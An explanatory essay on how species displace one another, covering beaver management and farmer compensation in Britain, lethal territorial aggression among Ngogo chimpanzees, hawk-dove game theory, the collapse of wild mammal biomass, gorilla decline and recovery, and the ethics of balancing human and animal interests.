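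Beavers and farmers want many of the same flat valleys. NatureScot gave advice or help in 124 cases in the year to March 2025. Of these, 94 per cent were in the Tay catchment, and dams were the main problem in 65 per cent. Beavers also dig into the banks that protect fields from floods. NatureScot's *SBAG Scottish Beaver Advisory Group Report* (2025) names damage to these banks as one of the hardest problems of living with beavers. After the storms of 2023 and early 2024, NatureScot's *Beaver Management Report* for that period concluded that beavers had probably contributed to some of the flood damage.

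Scottish farmers can apply for a licence to remove a dam or, if the damage is serious enough, to have the beavers trapped or shot. Of the 75 licences in effect in the year to March 2025, 37 allowed killing, and licence holders removed 119 dams. The table also includes earlier figures from NatureScot's *Trapping boosts beaver restoration efforts* (2024) and later ones from Rare Bird Alert's *Thirty-five conflict beavers moved to new Scottish homes* (2026). The second period covers 16 months and the others cover 12.

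| Period | Killed | Trapped | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63 | 45 | 108 |
| January 2023 to April 2024 | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 23 | 79 | 102 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 22 | 62 | 84 |

If Scotland has 2,000 beavers, licensed killing now removes about 1 per cent of them a year. That is unlikely to stop the population from growing, and NatureScot expects its next survey to show that beavers have spread further.

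England changed its rules on 28 February 2025. The environment department's policy, *Wild release and management of beavers in England* (Defra, 2025), requires anyone releasing beavers into the wild to have a licence and usually a plan for at least ten years. Releasing them without a licence can bring an unlimited fine or six months in prison. But the policy lets all existing wild populations stay and spread, including those that began with escapes or illegal releases, so people who put beavers in rivers before 2025 largely got what they wanted.

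English law protects beavers more than the crops they flood, and landowners must try milder measures before harsher ones. They can remove a dam less than two weeks old without a licence, but only outside the breeding season, according to the National Farmers' Union's *Eurasian beavers*. They need a licence to lower or remove an older dam that shelters a lodge or burrow. Only specially trained and licensed people can trap or kill beavers, and killing is a last resort.

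In *Beaver Update*, Otway, Pouget and colleagues (2026) announced two more licensed release projects in south-west England and said that Natural England, the government's nature adviser, was working with 30 other projects. They expected a national long-term management plan later that year. The National Farmers' Union (NFU) objected that releases were going ahead before the plan existed.

### Moving the animals

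Trapping offers farmers relief without killing the beavers, as long as someone else wants them. Trappers caught 79 beavers in Scotland in the year to March 2025. Of these, 47 went to other Scottish sites, 30 went to England and Wales, and 2 died in captivity. NatureScot spent £83,000 on the work, or about £1,050 per beaver, and its partners also contributed money.

Beavers may soon return to the farmers' land. NatureScot compared sections of river and found a strong correlation (0.80) between the number of beavers removed that year and the number removed since 2019. Conflict continued in the same places, probably because another family soon moves into good habitat after one leaves. Relocation also depends on finding rivers with room for more beavers, and the relocated families will breed and their young will spread along the new river.

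The latest large release shows how this choice of valley affects the conflict. On 30 October 2026 NatureScot approved the release of up to 15 beaver families in the River Ness catchment over three years. They will come from good farmland where other measures failed or were impractical. FarmingUK's *Farmers face no compensation as River Ness beaver releases approved* (2026) reports that farmers fear for low-lying land around Fort Augustus and elsewhere, including grass fields that feed livestock in winter. NatureScot replied that much of the catchment is too steep and rocky for beavers to build dams or dig burrows.

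### Giving up land, and being paid for it

Beavers do most of their feeding and digging within about 20 metres of the water. A farmer who leaves a strip that wide unfarmed beside a stream can keep most crops out of their reach and tractors from falling into burrows. The strip takes up 2 hectares for every kilometre of bank. It helps much less against flooding on very flat land, where half a metre of extra water can cover a strip ten times as wide. There is little evidence on how much damage such strips prevent in Britain. Defra promised in 2025 to collect figures on beaver damage and evaluate whether its support for landowners works.

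English farmers can get public money for tree guards, fences, expert dam management and giving rivers room to move, but neither England nor Scotland compensates farmers for beaver damage. More than 73 per cent of those who answered the River Ness consultation supported the releases, but people who reply to consultations are not a random sample of the public, and most of them will not have land that beavers flood. If the wetland is worth more to the public than the lost grass is to the farmers, paying the farmers could leave both better off. Without payment, farmers have good reason to oppose a release even when it benefits the country as a whole.

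If a government fully compensates farmers for beaver damage, they have less reason to protect their trees or move their crops. Bavaria pays compensation from a limited fund, so farmers there may get back only part of what they lose. Paying farmers to leave a strip of land unfarmed avoids some of these problems because they receive the money whether or not beavers do any damage.

### A pipe through the dam

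If people tear a hole in a dam, beavers usually repair it within days. A *flow device* drains water from the pond without giving them an obvious leak to repair. The installer runs a pipe through the dam and places its upstream end some metres away in the pond, inside a wire cage, so that the beavers do not hear or feel the water leaving. The height of the pipe sets the level of the pond, because water above that height runs off. In a heavy flood the pipe may be too small, and the pond rises until the flood passes.

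The best-known figures on how often flow devices work come from Michael Callahan, whose company installs them in Massachusetts. In 2005 he reported that 13 per cent of his pipes through dams had failed, along with 3 per cent of his fences around culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. Trapping had failed at 79 per cent of sites, mostly because new beavers arrived. His figures call for some caution because he sells the devices. In an older Mississippi survey of a different pipe design, landowners considered only about half of the pipes a success. Boyles and Savitzky (2008) studied flow devices beside roads in coastal Virginia and estimated that they saved the highway department about eight dollars for every dollar spent. Savings may be smaller on farmland, because a flooded pasture usually costs less than a washed-out road.

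NatureScot installed 11 new devices in the year to March 2025 and maintained eight. In the same year it spent about £30,000 on contractors for all its beaver advice and practical help. It found the devices effective where the water level could be a "compromise" between the needs of the beavers and those of the land manager, but it gave no failure rate.

Only the land manager can propose that compromise, whereas countries that want different global temperatures can make each other offers. Suppose a field drains properly as long as the pond is no deeper than 90 centimetres, and the beavers will stay as long as it is at least 60. Any level between the two suits both, and the manager will probably choose 60. If the field needs the pond below 40 centimetres, no level suits both. The manager can't ask the beavers for their minimum and has to guess it or find it by trial, though the beavers can't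 bluff about it either. If the pond is too shallow, they may leave or build another dam where the pipe has no effect.

People may have to bargain with each other before they can limit how high beavers raise the water. On the Deich Burn, a stream at Bridge of Earn, a dam on one property flooded a neighbour's garden. The land on the opposite bank had no current owner because its legal transfer had been delayed. NatureScot could license work on the dam, but the work also needed the landowner's consent. Some residents enjoyed the beavers, while others thought the law protected the animals at residents' expense. NatureScot did not try to remove the beavers because it expected others to take their place. After two homeowners agreed, the Beaver Trust put pipes through two dams, and the water stopped backing up into the gardens. The falling water exposed an older dam, which the beavers began to rebuild,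 and the stream now has a third pipe.

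## Chimpanzees who kill their neighbours and take their land

Between 1998 and 2008, the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed at least 21 members of other groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees began using that area, which added 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent, to their territory.

Members of a chimpanzee community share a territory. Males usually stay for life in the community where they were born, while females tend to move to another as they mature. Males do nearly all the killing of outsiders. Nobody knows whether they intend to gain land when they attack.

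### What the land was worth

Natural selection can favour killing neighbours only if the killers or their relatives end up with more surviving offspring. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, looked for such a gain by comparing the three years before Ngogo's expansion with the three years after it. They started the second period in February 2010, eight months after the chimpanzees moved in. Pregnancy lasts about eight months, so infants born sooner had been conceived on the old territory.

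Females bore 15 infants in the earlier period and 37 in the later one. Because the number of females and their ages had changed, Wood and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that a female of a given age would give birth. This chance was 2.3 times as high after the expansion, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 4.0. Infants' risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. A female who lived to 50 under the later conditions could expect 7.4 of her offspring to reach the age of three, compared with 2.2 under the earlier ones.

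Fewer infants were dying at Ngogo, so infant deaths can't explain the rise in births there. In primates, more infant deaths can lead to more births, because a mother who loses her infant soon becomes fertile again.

The forest might also have borne more fruit in those years even without the expansion. Fruit is the chimpanzees' main food, and earlier work had found a long-term increase in the supply at Ngogo. Wood and colleagues therefore compared the share of trees in fruit in each of the 36 months before the expansion and the 36 months after. They found no increase, and if anything fruit became a little scarcer. Their test result implies that a month picked at random from the earlier period would have a larger share of trees in fruit than one from the later period about 64 per cent of the time. The fruit counts came from the core of the old territory, according to Arizona State University's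 *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025). Counts from there are suited to detecting a general improvement in the forest, but they don't show how much food the new land added.

The study covers one community and one expansion, so anything else that changed around 2009 could have contributed to the fall in infant deaths. The numbers are also small, since a death rate of 41 per cent among 15 infants means about six deaths, and 8 per cent among 37 means about three. Wood and colleagues estimated that infants faced 5.7 times the risk before the expansion, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 21.5. If the earlier years were unusually bad, infant survival would have recovered somewhat without new land. Records from a nearby community that gained no land in the same years would help to rule this out.

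The benefit of the land is also hard to separate from the benefit of having fewer enemies. Chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants, so weaker neighbours could make infants safer even if their mothers ate no better. But the Ngogo males had been killing neighbours for about eight years when the "before" period began, and infants were still dying at a high rate. This suggests the land mattered, unless the neighbours became too weak to be dangerous only at the end.

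The figures don't include the neighbouring community. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that researchers did not know exactly how many chimpanzees lived there, so they can't say whether Ngogo gained more infants than its neighbours lost.

### Why animals usually avoid such fights

Animals of many species compete for food, mates and territory by threatening each other, and one usually gives way before either is badly hurt. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that this restraint can benefit the individual, because an animal that always fights will eventually meet another that does the same. Biologists had previously explained the restraint as good for the species.

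The hawk-dove game is the simplest version of their idea. Two animals want the same prize, which is worth 4 future offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its future offspring by 10. A "dove" makes threats but runs away if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of the prize and neither gets hurt, so each averages 2.

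| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 2 |

Hawks do very well when almost everyone else is a dove, and badly when they mostly meet each other. If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *h*). These are equal when *h* = 0.4. Hawks leave more offspring than doves when their share is below 40 per cent and fewer when it is above, so the share moves towards 40 per cent. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, as long as the harm is greater.

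In the stable mix of hawks and doves, each animal averages 1.2 per contest. They would average 2 if they were all doves, but a population of doves can't last, because a single hawk born into it would get 4 from every contest.

Animals can do better by following a convention, such as fighting for a place when they already hold it and retreating when they don't. If each animal is the resident half the time, it averages 2 and never has to fight. Among animals that follow this convention, a hawk, which always fights, gets 4 as the resident but −3 as the intruder, for an average of 0.5. A dove, which never fights, averages 1. Neither can spread, so the convention is stable.

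The ecologist Nick Davies found what looked like this convention in speckled wood butterflies near Oxford in the 1970s. Males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the resident always won after a short spiralling flight. If Davies removed a resident and let another male settle, the newcomer then beat the original owner. When he tricked two males into both behaving as residents, their contest lasted about ten times as long. Later researchers offered the simpler explanation that a butterfly that has been sitting in the sun is warmer and flies better. The opposite convention, in which the intruder always takes the place, is also mathematically possible, but animals that followed it would have to keep moving.

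### Eight against one

Hawks are rare in the game because each fight is between equals and an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. If the loss from injury were only 3, two hawks would each average 0.5, hawks would do better than doves against any opponent, and doves would die out. Chimpanzees can bring the expected loss from a fight far below that by attacking in a group. If a gang that catches a lone neighbour has only a 1 per cent chance of losing and being injured, it can expect 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 10 = 3.86 from an attack, almost the full value of the prize, and the resident can no longer punish intruders for breaking the convention.

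In 1999, Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, explained these killings with his *imbalance-of-power hypothesis*. Members of a chimpanzee community rarely all travel together, but look for food in parties that split and merge throughout the day, so a large party of males sometimes comes across a neighbour who is alone. The hypothesis predicts lethal attacks in species that defend group territories and split into changing parties, because their members can wait until they outnumber a rival and can kill it at little risk to themselves.

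Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, collected killings from long-term studies across Africa. In the 30 attacks between communities for which they knew the numbers on each side, attackers typically outnumbered defenders by eight to one. A typical attacking party had nine males and met a mother with an infant and no males. Of the 99 victims in the most reliable records, 62 were from outside the attackers' community, even though chimpanzees spend nearly all their time among their own community. At Kanyawara, in Kibale, researchers saw them meet outsiders on only 1.9 per cent of days.

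A gang risks little by attacking a neighbour, but it could usually get the same fruit that day by chasing the neighbour away. Killing the neighbour also stops it from coming back and leaves its community with one fewer defender the next time. The attackers share that benefit with males who stayed at home, which is another reason why males would join only if the risk to each of them was small. At Ngogo, males of the community had fathered all the infants, so the attackers' own offspring would have been among those that gained from the land.

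Bonobos, the chimpanzees' closest relatives, tend to travel in larger parties and are less often caught alone. Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. Bonobos from different groups often spend long periods together, although *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* shows that their meetings can also be deadly.

Even among chimpanzees, deaths from attacks between groups are uncommon in any one year. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* cites estimates of 69 to 287 such deaths per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, based on nine communities. In a community of 150, that is one death every two to ten years. These rates are similar to those from fighting between groups in small-scale human societies, although people, unlike chimpanzees, can bargain for peace.

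### Do people cause the killing?

Some anthropologists think chimpanzees kill mainly because people have disturbed them. Margaret Power argued in 1991 that the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, became violent because researchers handed out bananas in a way that frustrated them. Brian Ferguson of Rutgers University later widened this *human impact hypothesis* to include logging, deforestation and other changes that make chimpanzees compete harder for food.

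Wilson and colleagues tested the hypothesis with records from 18 chimpanzee communities, watched for a total of 426 years. They measured human impact by whether people had fed the chimpanzees, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance score. For the score, site directors rated habitat damage, hunting, harassment, the loss of predators, and how used to people the animals were when the research began. To test the rival explanation, they used the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to the eastern or western branch of the species.

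A model that used only the number of males and population density had 6.8 times as much support from the data as one that used the three measures of human impact. Ngogo had many males, a dense population and the highest rate of killing, yet people had never fed its chimpanzees and had disturbed them relatively little. Bossou, in Guinea, was the most disturbed site and had no recorded killings.

These results depend on a few unusual communities. When Wilson and colleagues left Ngogo out, density still had a clear effect but the number of males did not. When they added suspected killings, the number of males had a clear effect but density did not. No measure of human impact had a clear effect in any version of the analysis.

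Ferguson replied in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. He pointed out that 17 of the 29 killings of outsiders past infancy took place in just ten years, during two outbreaks at Gombe and Ngogo. Elsewhere there was about one such killing for every 35 years of observation. He also argued that males who kill to weaken their rivals should spare female infants from other groups, who might later join them, and their own group's male infants, who will grow up to defend it. Yet 13 of the 24 killed infants whose sex was known were of those two kinds. But a male may also gain from killing another male's infant because the mother can then conceive sooner, which weakens this objection.

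In *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, Horgan published a reply from Wilson and most of his co-authors. They noted that researchers had found evidence of killing at seven of the eight sites where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. Gombe's baboons had lived alongside the same people for almost as long as its chimpanzees without forming gangs to kill each other. These are good reasons to reject Power's version of the hypothesis.

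Ferguson's own version is harder to dismiss, because he agrees that chimpanzees compete for food and asks what made the competition so intense. In *Scale and Geopolitics at Ngogo*, he argues that prime food grew in old farm clearings at Ngogo, while people destroyed forest elsewhere in the park until 1992. He thinks these changes made the community exceptionally large, which made the killings possible. If he is right, the number of males and the population density are partly effects of human activity, yet the 2014 test counted them as evidence against human influence. Wilson and colleagues found that density was unrelated to their disturbance score, but such a score would miss a disturbance that improved the food supply.

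The study of births supports the view that killing benefited the Ngogo chimpanzees, as an evolved strategy would require, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it can't show why the community was strong enough to kill its neighbours. In an interview with Horgan (2025), *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, Ferguson says that human impact is "not the whole story" and that sex, status and power matter too. Both sides now accept that chimpanzees can kill without human provocation, but they disagree about how often that happens.

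### The winners split

The Ngogo chimpanzees have since turned on each other. Two clusters of friends, Western and Central, had long shared the territory, patrolled its borders together and groomed each other. On 24 June 2015 a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and then ran, and the Central party chased it. The two sides then avoided each other for six weeks, which researchers had never seen before. By 2018 they were separate communities with separate territories. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) gives their sizes as 83 and 107 chimpanzees.

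Between 2018 and 2024, Western chimpanzees killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* reports that another 14 Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness, and that researchers have recorded at least two more attacks since. One of the dead, Morton, killed in 2024, had been friends with Garrison, a male who ended up on the Western side. A photograph in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) shows the two sitting together in 2013.

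The attackers came from the weaker side, the Western group, which had 10 mature males in 2018 when the Central group had about 30, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*. This does not fit well with any theory that predicts violence from the total strength of each community. It is compatible with Wrangham's theory, because ten males who travel together can easily outnumber a few of the thirty. National Geographic's *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* describes Western patrols walking in single file to the edge of their territory to look for victims.

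Aaron Sandel, who led the study of the split, suspects that several events broke the ties between the clusters. Five adult males and a female died in 2014 and 2015, a new alpha male took over in 2015, and a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. Some of the dead had connected the two clusters. Similar changes came before the split at Gombe in the 1970s, the only other one on record. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities divide permanently about once every 500 years, so researchers have few cases to test explanations against.

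Sandel and colleagues also think the community's size may have strained its friendships and increased competition for food and mates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, the primatologist Miquel Llorente objects that the researchers infer these causes from correlations. He suggests that the community may simply have outgrown its resources, and he wishes the study had examined this.

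Ngogo's earlier conquest may have added to that pressure. In early 2010, just after it took its neighbours' land, the community had 154 members and about 23 hectares of territory for each of them. *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity* gives the community's size as roughly 200 around the time it divided. If the territory stayed the same size, each chimpanzee then had about 18 hectares, slightly less than the 19 that each of the 154 would have had without the conquest.

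## People and the wild mammals they displaced

People have displaced other mammals on a far larger scale than any chimpanzee community has, often without trying to. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

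| Millions of tonnes | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals at sea | 130 | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| People and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Cattle make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals and people make up 36 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

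### Weighing animals that nobody has counted

A species' biomass is the number of animals multiplied by their average weight. This is easy to calculate for people. There are 7.95 billion of them, with an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included, so together they weigh about 398 million tonnes. Governments count livestock too, but nobody has counted most wild species.

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected population figures for several hundred species. On land, these covered only about 6 per cent of species. For the rest, the team used a statistical model that predicts a species' biomass from its traits, the size of its range and how threatened it is (explained in Clark, 2023, *The most abundant mammals on Earth*). The gaps matter less than they seem to because a few large, common species make up much of the biomass, so the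 total depends far more on accurate counts of these species than of rare ones. Our World in Data puts the white-tailed deer at 12 per cent of the total on land, the wild boar at 8 per cent and the African savannah elephant at 6 per cent.

Critics thought the population figures were too low. They multiplied the densities that field researchers had measured by the area of each species' range, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) answers that this method would give Australia 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person, and the world ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have found over many years. The method overestimates populations because researchers tend to study animals in places where the animals are common. If deer live at a density of 10 per square kilometre in the best tenth of their range and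 1 elsewhere, the average is 1.9, and a researcher who samples only the best tenth will overestimate the population about fivefold.

The reply is convincing for large animals that people have watched for decades, but less so for small ones. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals. Even 55 million tonnes on land would raise the wild share of total mammal mass only from about 5 per cent to about 8.

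The figures for whales are more reliable. When the Milo Lab, the research group behind these estimates, compared two sets of data on about 30 whale species, the totals differed by a factor of only 1.3. The figures for 1850 are the least reliable, and Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) advises caution about all the nineteenth-century data. The best estimates imply a fall of 70 per cent in wild mammals since 1850, but the 2025 paper's summary claims only a fall of more than half.

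### Did livestock replace wild animals or add to them?

The decline began long before 1850. Many of the largest mammals died out as people spread across the world. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) found that the size of the human population predicted mammal extinctions over the past 126,000 years with 96 per cent accuracy. Human numbers grew through much of that time, so anything else that grew steadily might also have fitted well, but the study found that past climate, the main rival explanation, did no better than chance.

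Nobody knows how much those lost animals weighed. Estimates of the total weight of land mammals before or during the main wave of extinctions range from about 120 million to about 800 million tonnes. The highest estimate comes from work on methane, which grazing animals belch and ancient ice preserves in air bubbles.

Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, favour the high end. They assumed 10 tonnes of plant-eating animals per square kilometre on 62 million square kilometres of land that grazing animals could have kept open, and 1 tonne per square kilometre on another 71 million, for a total of about 700 million tonnes. The 10-tonne figure rests partly on places such as the Serengeti, which are famous for their herds, so it is open to the same objection as the kangaroo estimate. But a Spanish livestock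 census also supports it, implying 10.7 tonnes per square kilometre in 1750, as do estimates for the bison of the North American plains, which imply 10.3.

Livestock and pets now weigh about 650 million tonnes. If Manzano and colleagues' high estimate of the past wild herds is right, cattle and sheep have roughly replaced those herds and eat much of what they would have eaten. If the low estimates are right, people have added most of today's livestock by using fertiliser, fuel and better crops to grow more feed than the land used to supply. The high estimate implies a much larger loss of wild animals, but also that today's grazing is less unnatural than it seems.

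### Taking the plants

Land mammals depend on plants, directly or through their prey, so one way to measure displacement is to estimate how much plant growth people make unavailable to other species. Ecologists call this the *human appropriation of net primary production*. Net primary production is the plant material that grows in a year, usually measured as carbon. People appropriate it by harvesting it, which includes what their livestock graze and what they waste, and by preventing it from growing, for example by paving a meadow. The measure adds these two amounts and divides by what would grow if nobody used the land.

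According to Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, that potential growth was 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. People and their livestock harvested 10.3 billion tonnes, and changes in land use prevented a net 1.4 billion from growing. People therefore appropriated 11.7 billion tonnes, or 19 per cent of the potential growth.

| Land use | Area, million km² | Share of potential growth appropriated |
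|---|---|---|
| Crops | 15.7 | 68% |
| Grazing | 47.1 | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 11% |
| Towns and roads | 1.6 | 20% |

With fertiliser and irrigation, cropland produces about 10 per cent more plant matter than the natural vegetation would. But farmers harvest so much of it that other species are left with only about a third of what they would otherwise have. People appropriate the largest share of plant growth in Europe, at 36 per cent, and the smallest in Russia and Central Asia, at 13 per cent.

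Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives a global figure of 30 per cent, three times its safe limit. That limit is a tenth of plant growth before industrial times, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts at 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The 11.7 billion tonnes would be 21 per cent of that, so the different baseline explains little of the gap. The two figures must also differ in what they count as appropriated.

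Appropriation does not measure all of the harm. Cattle may eat only a small part of what grows on a pasture, but much of the rest is wood and roots that antelope cannot eat. The measure also excludes the harm done when fences keep wild animals from the remaining grass or when people shoot them.

### Killing, damming and warming

People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild animals in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. By one estimate, the region's forests produced only 2 million tonnes of mammals in 2000, and the forests have shrunk since. At sea, whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century. The losses of blue, humpback, fin and sperm whales account for most of the fall in marine mammal biomass.

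People also displace animals by changing the water or the climate. Irrigation dams have cut the range of the Indus river dolphin in Pakistan and India into 17 stretches of river. In 2014 Gill Braulik and colleagues reported that dolphins had disappeared from ten of them, mainly because farmers' canals take so much of the water in the dry season. The Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent, lived only on a low coral island north of Australia. The people changing the climate did not want its island or its food, but rising seas and storms repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants. In 2016 researchers concluded that the animal was extinct.

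Changes in land use do the most harm to wildlife on land. The Natural History Museum's *Destruction of forests and grasslands is biggest cause of biodiversity loss* ranks killing and harvesting second, pollution third and climate change fourth. In the ocean, fishing and hunting do the most harm, along with climate change. These rankings cover recent losses of all kinds of wildlife, so they may not hold for every group of mammals. One cause can also worsen another, as when a logging road lets hunters into a forest they could not reach before.

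### Gorillas

A large male gorilla can weigh more than twice as much as a man and is far stronger, but people with guns and snares can kill him easily. Few people dislike gorillas or want the leaves and stems they eat, and many of those who harm them are pursuing something else. For example, a gorilla caught in a snare set for antelope can lose a hand or die. Some writers on AI compare gorillas' dependence on people to the position people might be in if AI became far more capable than humans.

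Most gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of western Central Africa. In 2018 Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated that there were about 360,000, more than earlier researchers had thought, but that their number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate the population halves every 25 years. Hunting, forest loss and Ebola contribute to the decline. An Ebola outbreak in 2002 and 2003 killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. A female gorilla usually has only one infant every four to six years, so even moderate hunting can kill gorillas faster than they are born.

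Grauer's gorilla lives in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where war spread guns and drove people into the forest in the 1990s. Many went to dig for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and hunted for food. In 2016 researchers estimated that the gorilla population had fallen from about 17,000 to 3,800 in 20 years. A later survey raised the estimate of the remaining population to 6,800, which still implies a loss of more than half.

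Mountain gorillas have done much better. The Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and Congo meet, had about 250 in 1981 and 604 in 2016. With those in Bwindi, a forest in Uganda, the total came to 1,063. Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups of Virunga gorillas from 1967 to 2008. Groups used to people, which had daily guards and often veterinary treatment, grew by 4.1 per cent a year, while the other groups shrank by 0.7 per cent a year. Tourists visit the guarded groups, and Uganda charges most foreign visitors 800 US dollars for a permit.

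Some people lost their homes for this recovery. In 1991 the Ugandan government evicted the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering, from the forests it turned into gorilla parks. Many of them became landless labourers. Farmers now work the land up to the edge of both parks, so the gorillas have almost nowhere to spread.

### When the weaker side recovers

Stronger agents don't always displace weaker ones. Mountain gorillas are one exception, and whales are a larger one. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to stop commercial hunts from the 1985–86 season. There are now about 80,000 mature humpbacks, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. One population that breeds off Brazil had fallen from about 27,000 to 450 by the 1950s, but recovered to about 25,000 by 2019.

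The moratorium only partly explains the recovery, because humpbacks had had some protection since the 1960s. By then whalers had killed so many whales that hunting paid poorly, and manufacturers could use vegetable oil and petroleum products instead of whale oil. Commercial whaling also required expensive ships from a small number of countries, so only a few governments had to change their policies. The whales also still had their ocean habitat. Even so, marine mammal populations have only partly recovered, and the Antarctic blue whale is still at a few per cent of its former numbers.

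The North Atlantic right whale has been legally protected from hunting since 1935, but fewer than 400 remain because ships hit them and fishing ropes entangle them. A hunting ban does little to prevent these deaths. Saving the whales requires slower ships and different fishing gear, which cost money every year.

Wolves have recovered in Europe, a crowded and heavily farmed continent. Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues counted at least 21,500 in 2022, up from about 12,000 ten years earlier. Bears and lynx have also held steady or increased in much of Europe. Laws and treaties from 1979 onwards stopped most people from killing these animals freely. Meanwhile, farmers abandoned much hill land, forest grew back and deer multiplied, giving wolves more to eat.

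Wolves in the European Union kill about 56,000 farm animals a year, out of some 279 million. That is a small share but a serious loss for some shepherds, whose governments pay compensation. In 2025 the Union lowered the wolf's legal status from strictly protected to protected, which gives member countries more freedom to allow hunting.

In all these recoveries, people no longer wanted what they had been taking, or some people wanted the animals to survive and could overrule or pay others. The animals did not have to become stronger. The record better fits the rule that animals keep what people don't want and what people choose to leave them, both of which can change.

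### When one side cannot negotiate

Gorillas can't negotiate with people, and the ability to do so would not be enough to protect them. In Fearon's model, a side that would almost certainly lose a fight may end up with almost nothing after bargaining, and gorillas would almost certainly lose to farmers with guns.

Animals can't speak, so they can't trade with people, explain what they need or make promises. Tourists pay a great deal of money to see mountain gorillas, but people decide how to spend it. People also have to research how much forest a gorilla group needs, just as land managers have to guess how deep a beaver's pond must be. An elephant can't agree to stay out of the maize in exchange for a reserve, so villagers need fences and guards even where everyone wants the elephants to live.

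Other people can bargain on the animals' behalf, but they act on their own preferences. Suppose a patch of forest where gorillas live would be worth 50 to a farmer as a field, and visitors would pay 80 to keep it as it is. The visitors can buy the farmer out, and the gorillas stay. If the visitors would pay only 30, the forest becomes a field, however much the gorillas lose. A rare frog may lose its pond because few people have heard of the frog and would pay to protect it.

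Courts have mostly not given wild animals a way to defend their interests. In 2004 a US appeals court dismissed a case against the navy's use of sonar, which a lawyer had brought in the name of all the world's whales and dolphins. The judges said that the US constitution allows Congress to let animals sue, but that Congress had not done so. Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in 2022, when it ruled in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita that individual wild animals can have legal rights. Those rights still depend on people to bring cases and officials to obey the rulings.

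### Needs before wants

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor proposed rules for settling these conflicts. He held that every living thing has a good of its own and that all have equal worth. He accepted that killing a wildflower is as wrong as killing a person, other things being equal. His rules still allow people to defend themselves and to eat, because their own lives count as well.

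Taylor distinguished basic interests from non-basic ones. For people, basic interests include food, safety and freedom, and non-basic interests are the particular things that each person finds worth pursuing. Emmerman-Mazner (2012), in *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction*, sets out how his rules work:

- If people and harmless wild animals or plants both have basic interests at stake, each should get a fair share. People might set aside habitat for good, or take turns using a piece of land.
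- If a non-basic interest treats wild creatures as mere tools, as hunting elephants for ivory does, people must give it up.
- If a non-basic interest harms wild creatures only as a side effect, as building a museum or a park might, people may pursue it if it matters enough to them. They must choose the way that does the least wrong.
- People who cause harm under the first or third rule must make up for it with a comparable amount of good.

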